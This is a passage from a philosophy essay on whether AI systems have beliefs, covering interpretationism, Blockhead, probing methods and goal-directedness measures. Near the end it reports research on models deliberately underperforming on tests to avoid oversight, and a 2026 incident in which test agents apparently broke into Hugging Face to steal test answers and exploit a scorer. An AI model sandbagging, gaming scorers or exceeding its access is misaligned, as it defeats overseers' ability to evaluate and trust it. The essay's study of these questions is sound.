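This is a good defence of interpretationism as a method for identifying believers, but a weaker defence of the claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. A triangle with sides a billion light years long would still be a triangle, even though nobody could draw it. If interpretationism is an account of what belief is, it should also be right about machines that are too big to build. Dennett can say that our intuitions about such machines are worthless, since nobody can really imagine a table with 10⁹⁰ entries.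 That would give us a reason to ignore Block's verdict, but it wouldn't show that the verdict is false.

The appeal to physical impossibility helps interpretationists more if we consider machines that people could build. With 20 possible messages and three turns, the table needs 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 replies, which would fit on any phone. But the attitude explanation of this machine has very little power, because it fails as soon as we type a message that isn't one of the 20. Each extra turn multiplies the size of the table by about 20, so the table becomes too large to store long before the attitude explanation becomes powerful.

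For narrower tasks, lookup tables are already in use. Chess programs have tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces and show which moves keep a winning position winning. Nobody could read through a whole table, but if we assume that the program wants to win and knows how, we will correctly predict that it wins from any winning position. An interpretationist can deny that the program has beliefs on the grounds that it only plays endgames, much as a thermostat only switches the heating on and off. Block would deny it on the grounds that the program only looks up its moves. They would disagree about a machine that used tables for a much wider range of tasks.

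### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, which Byrne discusses. A computer on Mars uses radio to control a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer stores a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given a particular history and what is happening to the body now. The body therefore walks, talks and reacts to pain exactly as a person would. Peacocke concluded that the body is "just a Martian marionette" and has no attitudes.

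This case is harder for interpretationists than Blockhead in one respect, because they can't object that the machine only produces text. The body can also look for an umbrella when it rains, and its actions would satisfy the three criteria in as many circumstances as an ordinary person's would.

Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable and asks which features of the story are supposed to matter. If it matters that thinking Martians control the body's movements, an interpreter has to know whether the Martians really think. They might be marionettes controlled from Venus, whose inhabitants might be marionettes controlled from Pluto. The interpreter would have to know who has beliefs before attributing beliefs to anyone. But Byrne thinks that neither the Martians' intentions nor the computer's distance from the body makes a difference. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put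 it in the body's head, our considered opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same.

This seems right, and it matters for chatbots, which usually run in data centres far from their users. But without the Martians and the distance, Peacocke's case is just the list of conditionals, which is a lookup table for a whole body. The marionette story makes Block's argument more vivid but adds little to it.

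Byrne suggests that an interpretationist could still accept Peacocke's verdict. If being a hollow shell controlled from Mars rules out having beliefs, we can tell the interpreter when a system is one. Lederman and Mahowald's rule doesn't include such exceptions, though anyone could add them. But it is hard to know which ones to add. If we add an exception whenever a case seems wrong to us, we need some other account of belief to explain why those cases seem wrong.

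### What representationalists look for inside

Representationalists have such an account, since they require an internal state that carries the belief's content and helps to produce behaviour. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, adds that such a state can have effects because it is physical.

Blockhead has no such state for the belief that Lu reads French. It has one entry for the conversation in which we ask whether Lu can read a letter from Paris, and a separate entry for the one in which we ask who could translate a menu. If someone changed the first answer to "No", the second would stay the same. If a believer changed their mind about whether Lu reads French, both answers should change.

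*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes a similar change to a language model. Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, which normally completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They adjusted the part of the network that seemed most important for this answer until the output was "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. One adjustment therefore affected several replies, which wouldn't happen in a lookup table.

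But the change did not spread as far as a change of belief should. Chalmers notes that the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The results also depended more on words than on concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. On this evidence, GPT-J was unlike Blockhead, but it lacked a fully general representation of where the tower is.

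An interpretationist could use such experiments without becoming a representationalist. Power depends on how many circumstances an explanation covers, and those could include circumstances in which somebody edits the machine. The attitude explanation would then make wrong predictions about Blockhead, because we would expect editing one answer about Lu to affect the others. This is probably the best way for an interpretationist to agree with Block. But it gives up the idea that only outward behaviour in ordinary circumstances counts, and it would require a similar test for people, whose brains nobody can edit so precisely.

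Chalmers argues that researchers should aim to find whole attitudes inside AI systems, not only concepts. If we find that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, we still don't know whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether that representation is a goal, a belief or only a supposition. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

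No existing method comes close to this. The editing method works on one fact at a time. Other methods are better at detecting concepts than complete thoughts, and a model's written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

If researchers found something inside a language model that might be a belief, they would need a way to tell whether it was. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

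They look inside the model because they think its behaviour gives us too little to go on. Economists, for example, can find out how confident someone is by paying her for her forecasts. If she announces a probability *x* for an event, she receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of confidence is *p*, the payment she expects is:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²

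This is highest when *x* equals *p*, so she has a financial incentive to be honest. The method doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it.

Researchers can, however, read all the numbers inside the network. They often use a probe, a separate program that receives some of these numbers but not the sentence that produced them. They train the probe on numbers from sentences labelled true or false, then check whether it can classify new sentences. If it can, the network may be keeping track of which sentences are true.

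Herrmann and Levinstein's *accuracy* requires the beliefs a researcher decodes in this way to be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. The interpretationist's accuracy is a different requirement, which concerns our predictions of what the system will do. Those predictions can be correct even if the system's beliefs are false, as with the man who backs away from an imaginary snake.

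Herrmann and Levinstein ask for true beliefs because they want to explain why language models are so successful. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model whose developers had misled it. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test and because reasonable but false beliefs don't explain success.

Accuracy on its own is not enough to identify beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy, but their sentences included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences, so the probe had detected something other than truth.

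*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the model is confident that Paris is in France, it should not also be confident that Paris is not in France, and its answers should stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning. We can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. The test is weak because many things besides the model's beliefs are coherent, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe might pass it just as well.

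*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method works on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or plants. The evidence for this was mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different patterns in the network even for closely related kinds of sentence.

*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper into the rain. We then alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treats the sentence as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are difficult to design because what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals. A model that wants to deceive us benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

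Blockhead would fail at least the last two requirements, because nothing inside it both marks sentences as true and guides its answers on different subjects. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that every believer has to meet these requirements. They acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation at all, and they include uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. If a model kept track of the truth in a more piecemeal way, they would say it had beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. So failing their requirements is much weaker evidence against belief than Block's argument would need.

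Their reason for looking inside language models has also weakened since 2024. They wrote that the models don't plan far ahead and have no robust way of changing the world. Agents now edit files and run programs, so an interpreter has far more behaviour to work with.

### Friedman and Duede on behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (draft, May 2026), the philosophers Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside models still depend on behaviour. They object that probes are too crude to distinguish beliefs from other states with similar effects.

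Their main example is acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements.

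Beliefs respond to evidence and mostly stay the same from one setting to another, while what someone accepts can change with what is at stake. To find out whether a language model believes a statement or only accepts it, Friedman and Duede would vary the stakes and the evidence and see whether the model still treats the statement as true. They list other things to vary, including the model's training and instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it still has.

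They support their argument with a case from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunting that such broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

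This is a convincing argument that we need to observe behaviour to know what an internal state is doing, but it doesn't show that behaviour is sufficient for belief. Blockhead, given a large enough table, would respond to changes in stakes and evidence just as a believer would, so it would pass Friedman and Duede's tests. Friedman and Duede also aren't trying to defend interpretationism. They think researchers can answer many of the most urgent questions about language models, such as when to trust them, without deciding whether the models have mental states.

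### Davidson's stricter conditions

Even the founders of interpretationism disagreed about whether satisfying the criteria is enough to have beliefs. Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to clams and thermostats, but Davidson held that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs.

One of Davidson's reasons, given in *Rational Animals* (1982), is that nobody can have beliefs without understanding the difference between what they believe and what is the case. He imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He would be surprised, because he would realise that his belief was false. Davidson thought we come to understand this difference by communicating with other people, who may see that we are wrong.

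Another reason is that successful prediction may not settle what a thought is about. When a child learns to say "table", many things cause her to say it, including the table, the light it reflects and the activity of her own nerves. Davidson argued that the word, and the thought behind it, are about the table because the child and her teacher both respond to the table and to each other's responses, and the table is the common cause. He called this triangulation. On this view, a creature that had never interacted with an interpreter in a shared world would have no determinate thoughts, however well we could predict its behaviour.

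In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home, greets his friends and writes philosophy. In keeping with his emphasis on history, Davidson denied that the copy has any thoughts, because it has never met the friends it seems to recognise or learned any of the words it uses. Yet explaining the copy's behaviour by beliefs and desires would be just as accurate, powerful and tractable as explaining Davidson's that way. Davidson, whose work is one of the two main sources of interpretationism, thus rejected the claim that meeting these criteria is enough.

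It isn't obvious how well a chatbot would meet Davidson's conditions. It produces sentences and usually admits a mistake when a user points one out, but Davidson would want to know whether it understands that it was wrong or only writes what people write when they are wrong. The shared world is the biggest problem for a system that has only ever received text. A coding agent is in a better position because it shares a world of files and test results with the user, though not one of physical objects such as tables. Both can see that a program fails a test, and each can correct the other's account of why.

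Davidson's conditions also exclude dogs and babies, which most people would say have beliefs. They imply that Davidson's copy has no mind, even though nobody who met it could tell the difference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that many philosophers would want to attribute beliefs to rabbits. An interpretationist who does so can't appeal to these conditions to exclude chatbots.

### Quasi-beliefs

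In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to talk about what language models believe without first settling these disputes. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, so they hold that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

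He argues that language models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that these can explain much of what real ones explain. If a chatbot quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer and quasi-believes that a certain answer is the most helpful, we can expect it to give that answer. He thinks models are consistent enough for this on many subjects, though not all. He identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Like Goldstein and Lederman, he distinguishes it from the trained model.

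Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that by this standard ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users, even though ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in more than degree. The objection is good if any possible interpretation counts. But Chalmers requires an appropriate method of interpretation. If that means applying the three criteria, ELIZA has no quasi-desires, because we can predict its behavior better, and just as easily, from its keyword rules. Blockhead would still have a great many quasi-desires under the same criteria.

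Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Whether there is anything to decide depends on what the two sides disagree about. Chalmers and an interpretationist could agree on every other fact about a chatbot, including what it would write in reply to any prompt, how its network works and whether it feels anything, and still disagree about whether to say "belief" or "quasi-belief". In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers says there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are "at least partly verbal".

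Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other in everyday life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and argues that each can occur without the other. He thinks interpretationism is an attractive account of the everyday kind. If he is right, an interpretationist who says that Blockhead has beliefs in the everyday sense does not contradict a representationalist who says that it has none in the scientific sense.

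Using a new word for chatbots would not satisfy Block, who thought the machine had no thoughts in any sense. It would not satisfy Lederman and Mahowald either, if they mean that there is nothing more to a person's beliefs than the success of explanations that mention them. That claim is about people as well as chatbots, so a new word for chatbots would not settle it.

The choice of word also matters more for some purposes than for others. A traveller who asks a chatbot when to leave for the airport needs to know only that it quasi-believes her flight is at noon. If an instance consistently asks users not to end the conversation, a quasi-desire to continue is enough to predict what it will write when someone says goodbye. But to judge whether ending the conversation would be wrong, we have to ask what else, if anything, a desire needs before it matters whether we satisfy it.

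## Tests of how well beliefs and desires predict AI behaviour

We can ask how well beliefs and desires predict what AI systems do without first deciding whether good predictions are enough for having a mind. This requires a way to compare explanations based on beliefs and desires with rival explanations that doesn't depend on which sounds more natural. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and others have run related experiments on language models. Most of this work is about goals and preferences rather than beliefs.

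### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned two of Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses about a system. If the system is a device, it responds to its inputs according to fixed rules. If it is an agent, it chooses actions that help it reach a goal. An observer who sees only the inputs and the actions can then use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

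Here *A* is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, and *D* is their probability if it is a device. The formula assumes that the observer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Because the observer considers many possible goals and sets of rules, *A* is an average over the goals and *D* is an average over the sets of rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a shortest route, but made mistakes at an unknown rate. A device chose each move based only on its previous move and the square ahead. With four possible moves and six kinds of square, a device needed a rule for each of 24 situations, so there were about 280 trillion possible sets of rules.

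Suppose that the system moves right ten times along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, and the other three balloons are behind it. In Orseau and colleagues' formulas, if a goal makes all *T* moves the best ones, their probability given that goal is 1/(*T* + 1), averaged over every possible rate of mistakes. Only one of the four goals fits, so *A* is almost exactly 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. For a device that makes the same move *T* times in the same situation, the probability is 6/((*T* + 1)(*T* + 2)(*T* + 3)), so *D* is 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore:

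(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

This seems high for something that has only moved in a straight line. If we replace the device hypothesis with four simpler rules, "always go up", "always go down" and so on, and allow for mistakes in the same way, *D* also comes to 1/44, and the probability of an agent falls to 0.5. Like the animist who had never heard of gravitation, an observer using Bayes' rule can prefer an attitude explanation only because they haven't considered a better one.

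The method mostly gave sensible results in Orseau and colleagues' tests. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable on the agent hypothesis than on the device hypothesis, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device hypothesis was much more probable. In another test, the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the agent hypothesis was still more probable because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

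One system set off towards the magenta balloon and then went to the green one instead. The device hypothesis predicted this path better when the observer assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent hypothesis did far better when the observer allowed the goal to change occasionally. An interpreter of a chatbot must also allow for changes of goal, because the chatbot's apparent goals change with each request. But each change must make the agent hypothesis less probable, because almost any path would look purposeful if an agent could freely change its goal at every step.

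In the most revealing test, the system moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a probability of 92 per cent that it was a device. But both the device and agent hypotheses predicted the moves worse than guessing that each of the four possible moves had a probability of 1/4. If we measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so that lower scores are better, guessing scores 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, the device hypothesis 141.6 and the agent hypothesis 144.1. The 92 per cent means only that the device hypothesis predicted the moves better than the agent hypothesis did. Lederman and Mahowald require an attitude explanation to be good enough, and comparing the two hypotheses only with each other can't show that it is.

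### Doing better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well chance does, instead of with a rival explanation. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese to either its left or its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

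To calculate the score, we first suppose that the mouse wants the cheese, and give it a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then work out how mice with this goal would behave at different levels of competence:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it goes towards the cheese more and more reliably. Apart from this level of success, the model assumes as little as possible about what the mouse does, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 80 per cent. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for guessing:

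(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its moves just as well by knowing where the cheese is.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. As they made the system's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four. A system that did the task perfectly now scored lower for that goal, because many other ways of moving would also have succeeded. It still scored highly when they searched for the goal that best predicted its moves, because it always headed for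 the nearest goal squares.

The score adds up over decisions, so ten separate choices like the mouse's would give 1.9 instead of 0.19. A goal that predicts more behaviour therefore scores higher, which is part of what power requires. But the score counts only the situations the system normally encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of their world. An interpretationist would want to know what each system would do in the other's position.

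The score also depends heavily on which effects of the behaviour we look at. If a system always acts the same way in the same situation, we can say its goal is to perform exactly those actions, and it will get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. We have to look for goals in the text's effects, such as a repaired program.

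If a system follows instructions, the goal we attribute to it has to include the instruction. Suppose that half the time we tell a robot mouse to fetch the cheese, and half the time we tell it to avoid the cheese, and it always obeys. If the goal is just to get the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because it approaches the cheese as often as it avoids it. If the goal is to do what we said about the cheese, it scores 0.69. Similarly, we could predict little of a chatbot's behaviour from a desire to write about French history, but a great deal from a desire to do what the user asks.

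Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure fails when a goal is out of reach. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this because they take the score to measure evidence for a goal, and they say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The remedy is to put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does.

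In a harder example from Rajcic and Søgaard, two mice look for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. To predict what the first mouse will do, we have to work out why it thinks the second walked away, which may depend on what the second expects the first to do. The standard way of solving such problems takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows. People manage by not taking this reasoning very far, so explanations in terms of beliefs and desires may remain easy to use only if we accept rougher predictions.

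### An interpretation for every system

Both measures assume that some systems have goals that predict their behaviour well and others don't. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that whether this is true depends on which goals and beliefs we allow. They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist may attribute any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings to the robot, as long as the robot's behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if the beliefs were true. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation.

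Any system that doesn't act randomly can be interpreted as believing that it must do exactly what it does, because any other action would permanently ruin its chances of success. On this interpretation, a stone lies still because it believes that moving would be a disaster. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that some combination of goal and beliefs makes a system's behaviour the single best option if and only if the system is deterministic.

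The second result is compatible with a system acting randomly in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but she can't tell the exits apart or remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses her exit. If she turns off with probability *p*, she succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is a half, so her best plan is to toss a coin at each exit. Randomness in how a language model picks its words therefore doesn't by itself show that it has no goals.

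The recipe for the stone shows why an interpretationist needs tractability. The interpretation is perfectly accurate and, because it covers every possible input, as powerful as possible. But nobody can use it to predict a robot's next action without already knowing what that action will be. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are better or more natural, and suspect that the solution has to do with the limits on what real agents can compute.

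They consider their results a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish agents from devices by their behaviour. The challenge doesn't affect the experiment with the balloons, because none of the four goals was "move exactly as I do". MacDermott and colleagues exclude such goals by looking at the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves. But in both cases, the researchers had to decide beforehand which goals to consider.

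None of these measures fully captures tractability:

| Measure | Accuracy | Power | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Probability of the observed actions | Only for the path observed | Only in a proposed extension |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Improvement over guessing | More decisions count for more, but only in normal situations | No |
| McGregor and colleagues | Behaviour must be the best possible | Every possible input | No |

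Orseau and colleagues come closest. In the general version of their method, a set of rules that takes ℓ bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting favours simplicity, which is different from tractability, as the game of Life showed. They therefore suggest also penalising rules that are slow to compute, or adjusting the weights to the observer's own knowledge and computing power, but they did neither in the balloon experiment.

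Penalising slow rules also causes a problem, because the method doesn't count the computation needed to work out an agent's best way to reach its goal. If it penalises only devices for computing time, almost everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice, so that a goal of 10 bits has a weight of 2^−20 instead of 2^−10. But a goal can be short and still be hard to plan for. Anyone can use the simple description "it wants to win at Go" to predict that the program AlphaGo will beat an amateur, but it takes a very strong player to predict AlphaGo's next move.

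### Does a language model have stable preferences?

The largest of these experiments on language models tested preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

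They then tried to predict the choices by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utilities are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is 84 per cent.

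This is a good test of an attitude explanation because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. We would need to know a model's habit for every pair if those habits were separate, but if it has a stable ranking, 1,000 numbers are enough to predict its choice for any pair, even one nobody has asked about. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became more accurate as models got larger. They also found that larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that picked at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the probability was below 1 per cent.

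A ranking that predicts answers to only one kind of question has limited power, so the experiments with other kinds of question matter more. In one, the models valued gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100. Larger models gave each gamble a value closer to the average value of its possible results. The same was true when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of their values for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was to win. To predict that value, we have to combine what the model wants with what it believes about the election.

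Another experiment used 20 simple stories in which one situation could lead to another. In one, for example, working hard could lead to promotion. Larger models tended to value the first situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues changed the stories so that, for instance, working hard made promotion less likely. They take this as further evidence that the models value some things as means to an end. But a person who believed the altered story should have valued working hard less. The models may not have believed the story, or they may value hard work because people generally write about it with approval.

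Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a success, since the utilities came from a different kind of question, but they didn't predict many of the answers.

A critic could attribute much of this to the text the models were trained on. Most people would rather save a child than receive a parrot, and a model that has learned what people say will rank the two the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as the models got larger, and suggest that this may be because developers train them on much of the same text. But to show that training data also predicts the choices better, the critic would have to produce a ranking from the text alone and test it on the same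 pairs.

### Changing the wording and the order

If a model really prefers one outcome to another, its answer shouldn't depend on how we ask. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions from English into six other languages, added spelling mistakes, rephrased them and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also put the questions in the middle of long technical documents about software. In GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities estimated from the answers remained highly correlated across all these versions of the questions.

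The order of the options mattered more. When they had no strong preference, GPT-4o often chose the outcome labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over both orders. If a model always answers "A" when asked about a certain pair, it chooses each outcome half the time, and the average implies that it is indifferent between them. But someone who attributes indifference to the model will predict only half of its answers, when they could predict all of them by knowing that it always answers "A".

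For a pair like the child and the parrot, by contrast, we would expect the preference to predict nearly every answer and the habit to predict only half. How well preferences explain a model's choices therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind we include, just as GPT-4's accuracy at reversing sentences depended on how many of the sentences were improbable. A careful interpreter would attribute strong preferences to the model and use the habit to predict its other choices.

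The most surprising results are also the least secure. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by describing the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*, and then working out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is:

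e^(difference in *b* / *a*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.1 and that *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then about ten to one. But if each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose the Japanese lives only 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A small *a* means that the model hardly responds to the number of lives, so even a weak preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. This can happen even when the curves fit the utilities very closely, as Mazeika and colleagues report they do for GPT-4o.

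They also note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly. People sometimes deny preferences that their choices reveal, so the denial doesn't prove the preference is unreal. But when a person's choices and words disagree, we can usually look at what else she does. GPT-4o's choices and denials are both only answers to questions. A more informative test would be to give an agent a limited budget for medical supplies and see where it sends them.

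These experiments test beliefs only indirectly. To test a belief directly, we would ask a question in several ways and check whether the answers agree, both within a conversation and between conversations. If we only averaged over all the answers, we would miss cases like Balzac's wedding, where ChatGPT's answers to Frankish were consistent within a conversation but not between conversations.

### How well people predict a language model

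An explanation's tractability also depends on whether people who use it quickly and without help get the right answers. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people use a right or wrong answer to one question to predict whether the same respondent will get another question right. The questions came from 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but language models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it.

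A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one if people trust it with too many questions. In an invented example, people trust a weak model with 20 out of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model impresses them so much that they trust it with 80, and it gets 68 right. The stronger model gives more correct answers, but its accuracy on the questions people give it is 85 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the weak model. If each correct answer earns one point and each mistake loses ten, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −52.

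A person who can answer a difficult physics question can probably also do simple arithmetic, because people usually learn arithmetic first. This inference is less reliable for language models, as GPT-4's trouble with unfamiliar calculations showed. The experiment is therefore evidence against attributing to a model all the knowledge that a person who gave the same answers would have.

The study by Vafa and colleagues is weaker evidence against attributing beliefs to models at all. It asked people to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, not what the answer would be, and an interpreter can predict a wrong answer by attributing a false belief. People can also learn where a particular model is unreliable, much as they learn which subjects a friend knows nothing about. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't measure how accurately people predict the systems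 of 2026.

### Unable or unwilling

When an AI system fails at a task, we can still explain its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires in two ways. Perhaps it wanted to succeed but couldn't, or perhaps it could have succeeded but didn't try very hard. These explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen if we make the task easier. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by measuring how far a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal it has been set.

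The researchers first tested each model on the separate parts of a task. From these results they calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities, and compared this with how well it actually did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has two parts and a model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time. If the two results are independent, it should complete the whole task 81 per cent of the time. If it does so only 54 per cent of the time, its success rate is two thirds of what it could be.

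Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. So if we attribute to a model both the necessary skills and a strong desire to finish the task, we will often overestimate how well it performs. Attributing a weaker desire would give better predictions if the model falls short by a similar amount on other tasks. If it falls short on one task and not on another, we need a different explanation for each, and attributing the desire adds little to our predictions.

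Some of the shortfall may come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of desire. Combining two skills can itself be a skill, and a model may lose track of a long task even though it can do every part. If a person who can chop, fry and season fails to cook a dinner for eight, we wouldn't conclude that she didn't want to feed her guests. Evidence that a model is unwilling would be stronger if the model did better on the same task when more depended on the result.

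The method also assumes that the model does its best on the separate parts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models deliberately did badly in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a model hides its abilities in this way, we will expect too little of it on the whole task and mistake a half-hearted performance for its best effort. The paper also warns that a system with harmful goals may behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals. Its good behaviour then fits two different desires, so an interpreter has to find a situation in which those desires would lead to different actions.

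In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported an early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), which describes a later investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents had been assigning each other to learn how to exploit the automated scoring system, and that the attack became part of that research. This suggests that they also wanted to find out how to fool the scorer.

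## Whether the answer depends on who is interpreting

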